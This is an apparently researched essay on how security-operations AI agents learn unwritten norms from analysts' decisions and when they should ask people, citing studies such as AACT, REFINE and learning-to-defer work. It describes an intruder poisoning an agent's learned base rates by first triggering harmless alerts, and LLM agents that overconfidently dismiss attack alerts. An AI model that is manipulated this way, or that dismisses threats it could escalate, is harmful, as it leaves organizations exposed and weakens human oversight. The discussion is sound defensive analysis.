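Analysts' decisions reveal some of their unwritten knowledge. If they close the same kind of alert as harmless every week, an agent can infer that the activity is normal in that organization, even if no document mentions it. A learned norm is a regularity that an agent infers from past decisions or corrections. An agent can acquire norms by counting how analysts closed similar alerts, storing their corrections, following their written instructions, or training on their choices.

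### Counting how analysts closed similar alerts

The simplest norm is a base rate. Sophos, which monitors other organizations' networks, uses base rates on a large scale. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the company's system, which predicts whether an analyst would open an investigation into an alert. If an investigation is unlikely enough, AACT closes the alert before anyone sees it.

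For each new alert, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated the same category of alert over the past day, week and month, both for that customer and for all customers together. It also calculates how often analysts investigated alerts about the same users or machines, and how long ago the category last appeared for those users or machines. A trained classifier combines these figures into a score. The customer's own rates influenced the score more than the global rates did, which fits what the field studies found about situated knowledge.

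Over six months, AACT handled about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To measure its mistakes, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would have closed. By that measure, AACT missed 1.36% of the alerts that needed investigating, or less than one a week per customer. Nearly all the missed alerts belonged to incidents that also set off other alerts, which AACT sent to analysts. It missed two incidents completely, both because analysts had mislabeled alerts.

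This is good evidence that counting how analysts closed past alerts can save them a lot of work. But AACT predicts which alerts deserve a closer look, and many of those won't justify taking a machine offline. A base rate also describes a whole category, so an agent can learn from it that tunnels are ordinary at a university, but not that the student who ran this one graduated in June.

### Fifteen harmless alerts

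Suppose an agent has seen fifteen alerts of one kind, and analysts closed all of them as benign. The agent must estimate the probability that the sixteenth is malicious. An estimate of 0%, the rate observed so far, would be too confident.

A common remedy is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible rate of malicious alerts, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely before any evidence comes in. After n harmless alerts and no malicious ones, the estimated chance that the next is malicious is

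p = 1 / (n + 2)

For fifteen alerts this gives 1/17, or about 6%, but the true rate could be higher. There is a 95% probability that the rate is below the 95% upper bound u, where (1 − u)^(n + 1) = 0.05. For n = 15, u is about 17%.

| Harmless alerts in a row | Estimated chance that the next is malicious | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 15 | 6% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 248 | 0.4% | 1.2% |
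| 747 | 0.13% | 0.4% |

Isolating the laptop was worthwhile if the chance of a real attack was above 0.4%, and isolating the payment server at month end was worthwhile if it was above 40%. After fifteen harmless alerts, the estimated chance is 6%. At that rate, isolating the laptop costs $200 and prevents about $2,900 of damage on average, so fifteen harmless alerts don't justify ignoring the next one on a laptop. It would take about 250 to bring the estimate down to 0.4%, and about 750 before the agent could be 95% sure that the rate was below that threshold. The agent should leave the payment server running, because even the upper bound of 17% is well below 40%. But it should also have left the server running after five harmless alerts, when the estimate was 14%.

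The uniform prior is pessimistic, because most alerts are false alarms. Suppose that in other organizations' records one such alert in a thousand is malicious, and the agent gives that rate as much weight as a thousand local alerts. After fifteen harmless cases, its estimate is about 0.1%, and it should leave the laptop alone. The fifteen cases barely change that estimate, so the agent has to know whether the other organizations resemble this one.

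The calculation also assumes the alerts are independent. If one student's tunnel caused all fifteen, they count as roughly one observation about students in general.

If analysts have never dealt with a category for a customer, AACT instead sets the rate to zero, the same value as for a category they have always dismissed. Other inputs, such as the time since the category last appeared, may partly make up for this. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that a prior would be more principled.

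### Remembering corrections

An agent can learn much more from an analyst's correction than from a closed ticket. Suppose an agent recommends isolating a server because it opened thousands of connections, and an analyst replies that the company tests its website from that server on Tuesday evenings. An agent with memory stores the reply as a note and adds it to the model's input when a similar alert arrives. The note can include why the traffic is expected and when, so the agent can still flag the same traffic on a Friday.

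An agent has to retrieve the right note, and an old note can mislead it just as an old document can. The advantage of notes is that analysts record facts during their ordinary work, without stopping to write documentation.

Analysts may not give the agent corrections to learn from. Banstola and colleagues expected analysts in the university SOC to correct the agent in conversation, but the analysts sent it a follow-up message on only 17 of 108 tickets. The most common of these messages asked for raw evidence or a different format. Analysts usually edited the report themselves or wrote a new one.

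An agent could learn from those edits by comparing its draft with the final report, but it would have to guess why the analyst made them. If an analyst deletes a recommendation to isolate a machine, the activity may be harmless, or the firewall may already have stopped the attack. The rule "don't isolate machines for this alert" would be right in the first case, but in the second it would be dangerous the next time the firewall lets an attack through.

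### Instructions that analysts write

Analysts can also put norms into the agent's system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before every case. At the university, analysts could write and revise their own prompts to set which sources the agent tried first, when it dropped a line of inquiry, and how it laid out the report. Banstola and colleagues then measured how much of each draft the analyst reused in the final report.

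| Instructions | Tickets | Median reuse | Mean reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the analyst | 55 | 98.2% | 91.1% |
| Revised default | 15 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Original default | 38 | 69.8% | 76.1% |

These figures show that drafts fitted analysts' habits better when somebody had adapted the instructions to those habits, but not that the agent became more accurate. Reuse measures similarity in wording, and even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored around 50% because they mentioned the same addresses and machines.

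A draft can also score highly even when the analyst rejects its conclusion. Median reuse was still 94.2% on the 34 tickets where analysts deleted the recommended action, so the measure barely reflects the kind of disagreement that matters most for containment.

The analysts' instructions may have mainly changed the report's layout. The researchers altered only the layout in the revised default, and median reuse was almost as high as under the analysts' own instructions. Analysts who ask for the report they would have written anyway will keep more of it, whether or not its verdict is right.

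The three groups of tickets aren't comparable either. Analysts chose which instructions to use, and three people account for nearly all the tickets, so the differences in the table may partly reflect differences between those people. Someone who bothers to write instructions may already like the agent. The tickets also come from different periods, because the researchers added the revised default only in mid-July and changed other parts of the agent over time. On nine tickets, an analyst had started over with different instructions, perhaps because the first attempt went badly.

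Written instructions are still an attractive way to supply norms because staff can read them, add reasons and quickly delete a bad rule. But they can only contain what an analyst notices and can state. If each analyst keeps a private version, the same alert may lead to isolation on one shift and not on the next.

### Instructions that a model writes

A language model can also write the instructions, using analysts' past decisions. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) tested this on alerts from a large company's SOC. The system starts with 100 alerts of one kind and the analysts' decision to dismiss or escalate each. The model writes a short guide, an agent follows it on a few of the alerts, and the model revises the guide where the agent disagreed with the analysts. The system accepts a final guide only if an agent following it escalates every alert that the analysts escalated. If no guide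 passes, people keep handling that kind of alert.

Testing on all hundred alerts was important. In one run, two different revisions each produced the right answer on all five alerts they were based on, but accuracy on the full set fell from 86% to about 21%. An analyst who rewrites an agent's instructions after one bad case could do similar damage without noticing.

Chen and colleagues compared REFINE with ACE, a kind of memory that keeps adding lessons to a list. They tested both on 150 later alerts of each kind. The table shows the share of analyst-escalated alerts that the agent also escalated.

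| Kind of alert | No learning | ACE | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 97.7% | 84.3% | 100% |
| Suspicious programs | 77.3% | 58.0% | 80.7% |
| Stolen credentials | 82.7% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On later alerts about phishing and suspicious programs, the agent with ACE's lessons missed more threats than the same model without lessons, even though it had caught 99.2% of the suspicious programs it learned from. Its overall accuracy on the later alerts still went up because it dismissed more of the harmless ones. In effect, it had learned to dismiss alerts more readily, including some real threats.

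REFINE did better on missed threats because its designers refused to accept more of them in exchange for fewer false alarms. As a result, it escalated many alerts unnecessarily. On later alerts about stolen credentials, its overall accuracy was 54%, about the same as with no learning.

### Training on analysts' choices

An organization can also fine-tune the model on past alerts and what analysts did about them. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Feyzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes fine-tuning as updating a pre-trained model's parameters with a smaller set of data relevant to the task.

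Training might capture knowledge that analysts can't state, such as how strong a suspicion must be before they wake a colleague. Their choices show roughly where that threshold is, and a model could learn a similar one from enough examples.

An analyst's choice doesn't show the reason for it. Suppose analysts never isolate a certain warehouse computer. They may know that its alerts are always false, or that it runs the conveyor belts. In the first case, the agent should learn that an intrusion is unlikely, and in the second, that isolating the computer would be very disruptive. A model trained on the choices can imitate them without distinguishing between these reasons. If the company replaces the conveyor belts, only the second reason disappears, so the model can't determine whether it should still avoid isolating the computer.

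Fine-tuning also stores norms in the model's parameters, where staff can't easily find one and delete it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, points out that scoring systems that never update can't follow changes in the organization or in analysts' preferences. Sophos avoids much of this problem in AACT by keeping counts of past decisions in a database that updates within five minutes, while the classifier learns how much weight to give those decisions. If analysts start dismissing alerts about a machine, the scores change without retraining.

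### When closed tickets are wrong

A closed ticket records an analyst's judgement, which may be mistaken, and even researchers can have trouble settling the right answer. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave twelve analysts six cases based on real alerts from their own SOC. One case concerned connectivity checks that Windows machines make routinely. The study lists the case as a false alarm but calls it a true alarm in a footnote, because that machine should never have made such checks. Nine of the twelve analysts dismissed the alert. If the footnote is right, an agent that learned from them would have learned to ignore a real problem.

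Mistaken closures also tend to stay uncorrected. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that a closed alert may receive no further review, so a wrongly dismissed attack can continue undetected. Needlessly isolating a machine is much easier to notice because its user complains. An agent that learns from complaints will therefore be corrected far more often for acting than for failing to act, and will gradually become too lenient.

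Both Sophos and REFINE's designers include a step in which people recheck a sample of closed alerts. This helps, but a sample can easily miss rare mistakes. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 alerts in a week, two of them real intrusions, and analysts recheck a random 5%. They have only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the intrusions, and they still have to recognize it. Sophos gives every category of alert an equal share of the sample, which makes the sample more likely to include mistakes in uncommon categories.

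The agent can also learn from its own output. To prevent this, Sophos removes from its training data the alerts that AACT closed. That precaution doesn't help where analysts read the agent's draft before deciding, as they did at the university. One of them eventually told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." If the agent learned from that analyst's closures, it would partly be learning from its own earlier verdicts.

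### Decisions too rare to learn from

Counting works best for alerts that arrive by the hundred, but the most disruptive containment decisions are rare. Suppose a company has had three serious alerts on its payment server in five years, and one was real. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance that the next is real is 2/5, or 40%, which is also the threshold for isolating the server at month end. The 95% range is about 7% to 81%, too wide to settle the decision. The history also doesn't show how much disruption isolating the server at month end would cause, unless someone has tried it.

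Chen and colleagues faced the same shortage, although they deliberately included the real threats they could find. Analysts had escalated only 8 of the 100 alerts about stolen credentials that REFINE learned from. The later test contained only five escalated alerts about contact with an attacker's server, so the perfect scores in that row of the table aren't very reassuring.

The university tickets are also limited because analysts deleted recommended actions but never added any. An agent could learn from these tickets when not to act, but not when to contain something it would otherwise have left running.

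### Norms without reasons

Analysts may make a correct decision without being able to give a usable reason for it. In a test by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts made the right call in 60 of 72 decisions but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those. In one case, the alert was for developer traffic that a firewall rule deliberately allowed. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed it, but only one could explain why. Some confirmed that the traffic had simply felt normal.

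They had only thirty minutes for all six cases, and some may have known more than they wrote. But analysts are often rushed on ordinary shifts too, so their tickets may be no more informative.

An agent that has learned to dismiss the developers' traffic without learning why has no reason to stop if the company withdraws the firewall rule. In an example from the REFINE paper, analysts can safely dismiss alerts about a malicious address once the firewall blocks it. If somebody later removes the block by mistake, dismissing the same alerts could let an attack through.

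One partial remedy is to discard old decisions. AACT calculates its rates from at most the last 30 days, and REFINE writes a new guide from recent alerts when its performance drops. But an agent that keeps only a month of decisions will have no record of the last annual audit when the next one happens. Recent alerts may also include none of the serious incidents that the agent most needs to retain.

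Ordinary activity can change quickly even when the detection rule stays the same. In the later alerts about stolen credentials, 87.7% of the harmless ones came from programs that were not in the data REFINE learned from, such as new security software. REFINE correctly dismissed 87.5% of the harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. It escalated the rest, which made extra work for analysts. An agent that isolated machines when in doubt would have disrupted people's work whenever the company adopted a new application.

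### Copying bad habits

An agent that learns by imitating analysts will also learn their shortcuts. One of the lowest-scoring analysts in Moosmann's study finished in 18 minutes, expressed high confidence and never looked at the detailed fields in the alerts. Adam, the composite analyst, followed procedures he doubted but never recorded his doubts, so an agent trained on his tickets would learn to wipe machines whenever the procedure required it.

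Habits can also favor powerful people. Suppose an analyst once isolated the chief executive's laptop over a false alarm and was reprimanded. Since then, the team has phoned executives before acting, but still isolates everyone else's laptops immediately. An agent trained on these decisions will require stronger evidence before isolating an executive's laptop.

Some of that caution may be sensible, because interrupting an executive can be more disruptive. But an intruder using an executive's account can do more damage, so the threshold shouldn't necessarily be higher. The tickets don't show how much of the difference comes from judgement about disruption and how much from fear of another reprimand. Somebody with authority has to decide which parts of the habit the agent should copy.

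Turcotte and colleagues suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to decisions on which several analysts agree. This would reduce the effect of one person's mistakes, but it wouldn't remove a habit the whole team shares and could even strengthen it. Experience may also be a poor guide, since one of Moosmann's participants with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest explanations.

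### Intruders who imitate what is normal

An intruder can exploit a norm without knowing that an agent has learned it. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) describes attackers who use a system's own legitimate commands, which makes their activity statistically similar to harmless work. Tools that rank alerts by how common the events are handle such attacks badly. At the university, every harmless tunnel that students had already set up would make an intruder's tunnel look more normal.

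A more patient intruder could first make the activity look normal. In the invented example, fifteen harmless alerts reduced the estimated chance of an intrusion from 50% to 6%. Someone who controls an employee's account could trigger fifteen alerts by copying unimportant files to an outside address, wait for analysts to close them, and then copy the customer database.

Turcotte and colleagues consider this a low risk for AACT because the attacker would have to keep producing harmless-looking activity and fool the analysts each time. They think a sophisticated attacker would more likely try to avoid triggering alerts at all. That seems reasonable for an outsider, but an employee or a long-term intruder may know what analysts usually dismiss. REFINE's designers assume that nobody manipulates the alerts or the decisions it learns from.

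An agent should give a base rate less weight when the new case differs from past cases in something an intruder would need to change. Fifteen harmless transfers of small files are weak evidence about a transfer of the customer database, even if they all set off the same alert.

### Using a norm in another organization

A norm from one organization can be badly wrong in another. An agent that learned at the university to ignore tunnels would also ignore them at a bank that forbids them.

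Some norms do carry over between organizations. Turcotte and colleagues also tested AACT on simulated attacks against eight networks, where it caught 91% of the malicious alerts. A simple count of how often each category of alert was malicious, pooled across all the networks, caught 88% while closing the same number of alerts. But the simulated alerts came from only three detection systems and varied far less than Sophos's real ones, so the test probably understates how much organizations differ.

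Norms from elsewhere are most useful as a prior that local evidence can change. An agent newly deployed at the bank could start from the rates at other banks, but a few thousand harmless tunnels at universities should barely affect its estimate. Choosing the right comparison again requires local knowledge. A bank's research laboratory may have more in common with a university than with the bank's branches, and a new agent won't know the laboratory exists unless someone tells it.

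## When should an agent ask a person, and whom?

An employee who started an unusual file transfer can usually explain it in a sentence, even if no record mentions it and no analyst has seen one like it. An agent can ask the employee instead of guessing. Escalation means handing a person a decision, or a question the agent needs answered before it decides. Asking takes time, during which an intruder may be doing damage, and the people who know the most usually have other work to do.

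### What an answer is worth

In the earlier example of the payment server at month end, the alert has a 10% chance of being real, isolating the server costs $400,000, and isolation would prevent $1,000,000 of damage from a real intrusion. This time, the agent can ask somebody who knows whether the activity is legitimate, but an intruder would do $5,000 of damage for each minute the agent waits. These figures and those for the laptop below are invented.

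If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to leave the server running, which costs $100,000 on average. Asking is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

If the agent asks, it isolates the server only when the intrusion is real. That happens one time in ten, so the interruption costs $40,000 on average. Each minute of waiting adds $500 on average, because there is only a 10% chance that anyone is doing damage. For a wait of t minutes,

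cost of asking = $40,000 + $500 × t

An immediate answer saves $60,000. The saving shrinks every minute and is gone after two hours.

Isolating the laptop costs only $200, so an agent that can't ask anyone should isolate it. An intruder in this example does $250 of damage a minute, and asking first is worthwhile only if the answer comes within about seven minutes.

| | Laptop | Payment server |
|---|---|---|
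| Best choice without asking | Isolate it | Leave it running |
| Average cost of that choice | $200 | $100,000 |
| Average cost with an immediate answer | $20 | $40,000 |
| Average cost of each minute's wait | $25 | $500 |
| Longest wait that pays | About 7 minutes | 2 hours |

For the laptop, the agent can wait 79 minutes when the chance of a real intrusion is 1%, but less than one minute when it is 50%. The server's two-hour limit doesn't depend on that chance, as long as the alternative is to leave the server running. After two hours an intruder would have done $600,000 of damage, so isolating the server would prevent only the remaining $400,000, which is what isolation costs.

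An even better option for the laptop is to isolate it first and ask afterwards. If the $200 is the cost of a lost eight-hour day, ten minutes offline costs about $4. This works because somebody can release the laptop and the user can carry on. It doesn't work for the payment server if even a short interruption makes the month-end run fail.

### Who knows?

The calculation assumes that the agent asks somebody who can settle the matter. Different people can answer different questions:

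| What the agent needs to know | Who probably knows | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Did somebody do this on purpose? | The user, or the machine's administrator | An intruder may reply from the user's account |
| What would an interruption stop? | The system owner and the people who use the system | Nobody may know every dependency |
| Is this normal here? | An experienced analyst | Common activity can still be an attack this time |
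| May somebody stop it now? | Whoever has the authority at that hour | That person may know nothing about the activity |

Putting names in the middle column also takes local knowledge. In *Toward Understanding Distributed Cognition in IT Security Management* (2011), Botta, Muldner and colleagues used interviews with 35 IT professionals from 16 organizations to study how security staff find and use each other's knowledge. They describe the work in terms of cues and norms. A cue is a signal people use to work out when or how to act, such as 40 messages in an email folder that normally gets five. A norm is a standard or habit that keeps people's work consistent, such as expecting colleagues to acknowledge an urgent email. People need norms to interpret cues, since 40 messages are alarming only to somebody who knows that five is usual.

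One of these norms is a shared understanding of who knows what, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner called transactive memory. Small organizations rarely have trouble with this. One administrator told the researchers that people there had been around for years and knew whom to contact. In a large organization, reaching the right person can depend on luck. At a financial company, a human resources manager saw the IT security manager walk past and stopped him to mention a suspicious email. It was part of an attack aimed at a few chosen people, only three of whom reported it. The security manager tracked down the attacker's server and got the website disabled. The human resources manager recognized him and knew his job, but would probably not have thought to tell an agent.

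An agent can start with the formal owner in the asset inventory, then look at who administers the machine and who resolved its past tickets. One organization in the study used standard labels on its machines so staff could quickly find a machine's location and owner during an incident. When somebody replies "ask Jane, she set that up", the agent should store that answer, because it may not be in any record.

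Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Another manager in the study had to patch a serious weakness in the Windows machines during a busy period. The patch might break some services, so he emailed the three administrators who would have to be ready. None of them acknowledged the message, and the machines stayed exposed for five days. Botta and colleagues, who heard only the manager's side, suspect that the administrators had conflicting priorities and didn't realize he expected an answer. People who receive the same message may also each leave it to the others, so an agent should probably put each question to one named person and set a time after which it asks the next.

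Senior people should usually come late in that order. The analysts Cho and colleagues interviewed would rarely contact the chief information security officer (CISO) before confirming the facts, unless critical assets were at stake.

How the agent contacts a person also matters. *Security practitioners in context* found that people disagreed about chat. Some got immediate answers to specific questions, while others found it distracting and couldn't count on a reply. The study also describes staff who took an email reply from an authorized person's account as proof that the person had agreed, because only logged-in users could send email. During an intrusion, someone with a stolen password could approve their own activity this way. The agent should therefore use a channel that can't be accessed from the suspected account, such as a phone number from the personnel records.

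### What a good question contains

When an incident starts, Cho's analysts want to know who and what it affects, how far it has spread and since when. A question that includes these facts spares the recipient from having to ask for them. For the payment server, it might read:

"At 2:10 p.m. the payment server began sending files to an outside address it hadn't contacted in the past year. The transfer uses the backup account and is still running. No change record mentions it. Do you know who started it, and why?"

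When an agent sees an unusual data transfer from the payment server, it can ask the database administrator why the transfer happened, which the administrator may know. "Approve isolation of the payment server?" requires a judgement about risk that the administrator may be in no position to make. "Is this the monthly backup?" is quicker to answer, but a busy person may say yes because it sounds right. Asking why also gives the agent an explanation to check. If the answer is "the monthly backup", last month's logs should show a similar transfer.

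The message should also include a deadline, what will happen after that, and an easy way to reply "I don't know, try somebody else". If nobody answers and the owner hasn't authorized something different in advance, the agent should normally make the best choice it can without an answer. That means leaving the payment server running and isolating the laptop.

The agent should keep its own argument short and show the recipient the log entries, which are safer. One engineer interviewed by Thurner, Jost and colleagues said that a language model can give sound reasoning even when it is wrong. A persuasive case for isolation may therefore make the recipient less likely to object.

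### Act first or ask first?

Between January 2025 and April 2026, Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 people who worked in the SOCs of 17 organizations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026). The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or CISOs, and three red teamers, who attack their own organization to find its weaknesses. In interviews that averaged 79 minutes, they listed possible uses for language models, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against it. All had used language models, most lived in Western Europe, and the researchers found ten through their own contacts. The results show what interested practitioners believe, which may differ from what the models can do.

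Two experienced analysts disagreed about automated response. One, who worked for a company that runs security for other organizations, considered automated actions too risky and doubted they were feasible. The other, who worked in an organization's own SOC, thought acting late was riskier than acting on a model's mistake: "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal". An administrator could unlock it the next day.

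Each position makes sense for some containment decisions. Locking an ordinary employee's account overnight, like isolating the laptop, disrupts little work and can stop an intruder who might otherwise use the account for hours. But a SOC manager in the same study pointed out that a model might block a legitimate partner's domain or isolate a critical server. Reversing that action the next morning would not recover any orders lost in the meantime. The analysts' employers may also partly explain the disagreement. Someone who locks a colleague's account can apologize in person, while a provider that shuts down a customer's server may lose the customer. Thurner and colleagues don't report whether either analyst saw it that way.

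The CISOs also said that automation was essential because there were so many alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already used a language model for part of the response to "impossible traveler" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. The volume of alerts is a good reason to automate triage, but a much weaker reason to let an agent isolate important servers without asking, since that decision should come up rarely enough for a person to consider each case.

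### Learning to defer

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which software learns when to leave a decision to a person. A predictive model labels each case, and a deferral model either accepts the label or passes the case on. *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration* describes the aim as deferring when a person is more likely than the model to be right. With costs included, the system should defer when

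expected cost of the model's errors > expected cost of the person's errors + cost of asking

Whether an agent should ask a person depends on more than how unsure the model is. Asking wastes time if the person would also be guessing, but even a fairly confident model should ask when a mistake would be very serious and the person certainly knows the answer. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) points out that existing research had neglected the consequences of errors and other practical matters.

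*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to alert triage. Four classifiers vote on how severe an alert is. If the analyst has already judged a matching alert, the system reuses that judgement. Otherwise the deferral model decides whether to ask the analyst. If it asks, the analyst's answer counts for or against that decision, so the model gradually learns which alerts are worth asking about.

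The researchers simulated twelve weeks with about 400 alerts an hour and one analyst, who had 48 minutes in each hour to review them. They took the alerts from two public datasets of network attacks. For the most severe category, critical alerts, the results were:

| | UNSW-NB15 dataset | CICIDS2017 dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers alone: rated correctly | 84.1% | 62.4% |
| Learned deferral: share of critical alerts it reached | 99.7% | 63% |
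| Learned deferral: rated correctly among those | 97.7% | 100% |

A simpler rule, which asked the analyst whenever fewer than three of the four classifiers agreed, did much worse. It rated 86.4% correctly on the first dataset and 60% of those it reached on the second. On the first dataset, the learned system also went from asking 16 times an hour early on to 10 at the end.

The perfect score on the second dataset is much less impressive than it looks, because the analyst's time ran out before the system reached 205 of the 553 critical alerts. The system sorted each hour's alerts by the classifiers' ratings, so critical alerts wrongly rated harmless went to the back of the queue. The classifiers had rated about 345 critical alerts correctly, and the system reached 348. If these were mostly the same alerts, the system used the analyst's time to confirm correct ratings and missed the ones that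 needed correcting.

In the simulation, software stood in for the analyst and looked up the correct answer in the dataset, so it never made a mistake. A real analyst would make some, and the system would store and reuse those wrong answers. The researchers had also removed the network addresses from the data, so the system couldn't identify which machine an alert concerned. The study is decent evidence that software can learn to ration an expert's time, but it doesn't show that software can detect when it lacks a fact about the organization.

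Other research addresses whom to ask. *Why Ask One When You Can Ask k?* (2025) presents a method for sending each case to the most cost-effective group of experts. In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) note that trained deferral models need significant retraining when the experts change. Their alternative needs no training. It identifies which labels are still plausible and picks the expert who is best at telling them apart. This would suit a SOC with high staff turnover, but the software would still need information about what each new person knows.

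### Confident where it should doubt

An overconfident agent will ask too rarely. Suppose it is 95% sure that the payment server is compromised, but alerts like this one are real only 60% of the time. At 95%, the agent finds it worth waiting about four minutes for an answer before isolating the server, whereas at 60% it would be worth waiting 53 minutes.

Language models seem prone to this. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* compares five common ways of organizing an agent's reasoning on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack. All five missed at least 40.4% of the attack-related alerts. When an agent's searches returned nothing, which would have been a good reason to ask a person, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of those alerts.

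Telling the agent to check its own work made its decisions less accurate. One review method corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but introduced 132 new errors. A design with three agents did better. One agent proposes a decision, another challenges it, and a third judges between them and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert. This design missed only 3.1% of the attack-related alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Since 18% of all alerts were attack-related, only about a dozen of those it escalated were harmless.

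That is a large improvement, but the test was narrow. Two detection rules for web servers produced 220 of the 225 attack-related alerts and no harmless ones. Anyone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules, dismissed the rest, and missed fewer attacks than the best design. This also makes the 40% look worse, because knowing how often each rule's alerts were attack-related would have prevented nearly all the misses.

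The model's own probability can be an unreliable guide to when the agent should ask a person. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) warns that such scores are usually miscalibrated, so verdicts scored at 90% aren't right 90% of the time. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (2026), CrowdStrike researchers found that step-by-step reasoning made these probabilities less useful for automated triage. They trained a second model to read the reasoning and estimate whether the verdict was right. When they used a model without this training, the system could no longer identify any cases with high confidence.

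*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) proposes a stricter rule. Software first measures how wrong the model tends to be on alerts with known answers. For each new alert, it then lists every type of attack that is still plausible and acts automatically only if exactly one remains. This should catch many alerts with more than one plausible explanation, but it wouldn't help with the finance director's secret takeover, where the records left only one, a stolen password. Before an action as disruptive as isolating the payment server, the agent should ask even when only one explanation seems plausible, if an answer could arrive in time.

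### When the person doesn't know either

The person on call at night may have less context than the agent, especially if they are new to the team. Ten of the people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worked in SOCs that serve other organizations, where an analyst may never have spoken to anyone who uses the machine they are investigating.

The problem is worse when people don't realize what they don't know. In one incident that Botta and colleagues describe, a database of confidential client information disappeared. Staff had mistakenly put it outside the organization's firewall, where anyone on the internet could reach it, and had kept too few logs to show what happened. According to the researchers, the people responsible didn't ask for help because they couldn't see that they lacked the expertise. If an agent had asked them whether the database was in the right place, they would probably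 have said yes.

Suppose the person asked about the payment server wrongly clears 20% of real intrusions and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless alerts. The average cost after an immediate answer rises from $40,000 to $70,000, and the longest worthwhile wait for an answer falls from two hours to 75 minutes. A mediocre source is therefore still worth asking, but the agent should not wait as long for the answer. The agent can reduce the risk by asking how the person knows. "I started the transfer myself" is much better evidence than "that's probably fine".

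### Requests that nobody reads

A SOC manager in Thurner's study warned that review might gradually stop. People use a language model every day, it works, and at some point "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" Then they skip it again, until the model is making the decisions and nobody has noticed. He wasn't reporting an incident, but a few participants admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output, citing time pressure, fatigue and growing trust, among other reasons. Some participants may have overstated how carefully they check, so the real rate of unread approvals is unknown.

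It wouldn't take many unread approvals to make asking pointless. Suppose the agent asks a person for approval to isolate the payment server. Each unread approval costs $400,000 if the case is harmless. If the person approves more than one request in six without reading it, the agent would do better to leave the server running and never ask.

Most participants also wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final check to people. These two wishes conflict, because false alarms lead people to stop reading. The best design in the test of 1,247 alerts escalated only about 1% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 mostly harmless alerts a day would still get about 100 needless requests. If ten of those alerts were real attacks, more than nine in ten requests would be false alarms.

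Agents can ask fewer questions by asking about the cause of a group of alerts instead of about each alert. The manager who worried about skipped reviews also had a model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft. One question about the backup schedule would have been enough, provided the agent remembered the answer. It also helps to ask for a fact instead of an approval, because a person can click "approve" without reading but has to at least find out which transfer is in question to say who started it.

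### Intruders who don't wait

The two-hour limit for the payment server depends on the invented rate of $5,000 a minute. If an intruder with automated tools did damage ten times as fast, that limit would fall to 12 minutes and the limit for the laptop to about 43 seconds. The rate of damage may also vary during an attack. If an intruder spends half an hour copying passwords and then encrypts everything at once, stopping to ask a person does little harm during that half hour but is useless afterward.

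There is little evidence about how quickly people answer. In Canale's simulation, containing an attack with human review took a median of about 29 minutes. That is fast enough for the payment server on the original figures, but far too slow for the laptop, or for the payment server against the faster intruder. Some people never answer, like the three administrators who didn't acknowledge the email.

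While it waits for an answer, the agent can keep collecting evidence, contact the next person before the first deadline passes, and take steps that interrupt very little. On the payment server, it could block the one unfamiliar address and leave the payment connections alone. If the transfer turns out to be harmless, somebody has to restart it, which is usually a minor inconvenience.

### Fewer people to ask

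Agents may also reduce the number of people who can answer their questions. The analyst who considered automated actions too risky also expected people to lose skills as they got used to language models, and asked, "How many people can still read a conventional map nowadays?" He feared that a SOC would eventually have a generation of staff who couldn't work without the models.

That was a prediction, and none of the studies here measures such a loss. But it is plausible, because newcomers learn much of the job from experienced colleagues. An engineer in Thurner's study was pleased that junior analysts could now ask a language model instead, which left senior staff more time for important work. The juniors probably get faster answers, but they lose the chance to hear what the senior analyst would have added without being asked, and the senior analyst no longer finds out what they don't understand.

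However, if an agent removes thousands of harmless alerts, the remaining ones may give people better practice at recognizing attacks, as the experiment by Dutt and colleagues suggests. People would get worse practice at recognizing what is ordinary on the network, which is the knowledge the agent needs most from them.

The loss could stay hidden for years, because the agent would keep handling routine cases well while experienced people left, as many of Colonial Pipeline's manual operators had. A SOC can guard against this by having newer analysts work through some routine alerts without the agent. It can also send some of the agent's questions to a junior and a senior analyst together, so the junior hears the answer and the reason for it.

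## How can the three routes be combined, and how would anyone know that it works?

A security agent can look facts up in records, learn them from analysts' decisions, or ask people, and each route suits different facts. Records work well for facts that change slowly, such as what a machine does. Learning from decisions works well for frequencies, such as how often a kind of alert was real last year, which few people could say from memory. Authority and one-off exceptions have to come from people, who can often supply them in advance.

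| Unwritten fact | Main source | If that source fails |
|---|---|---|
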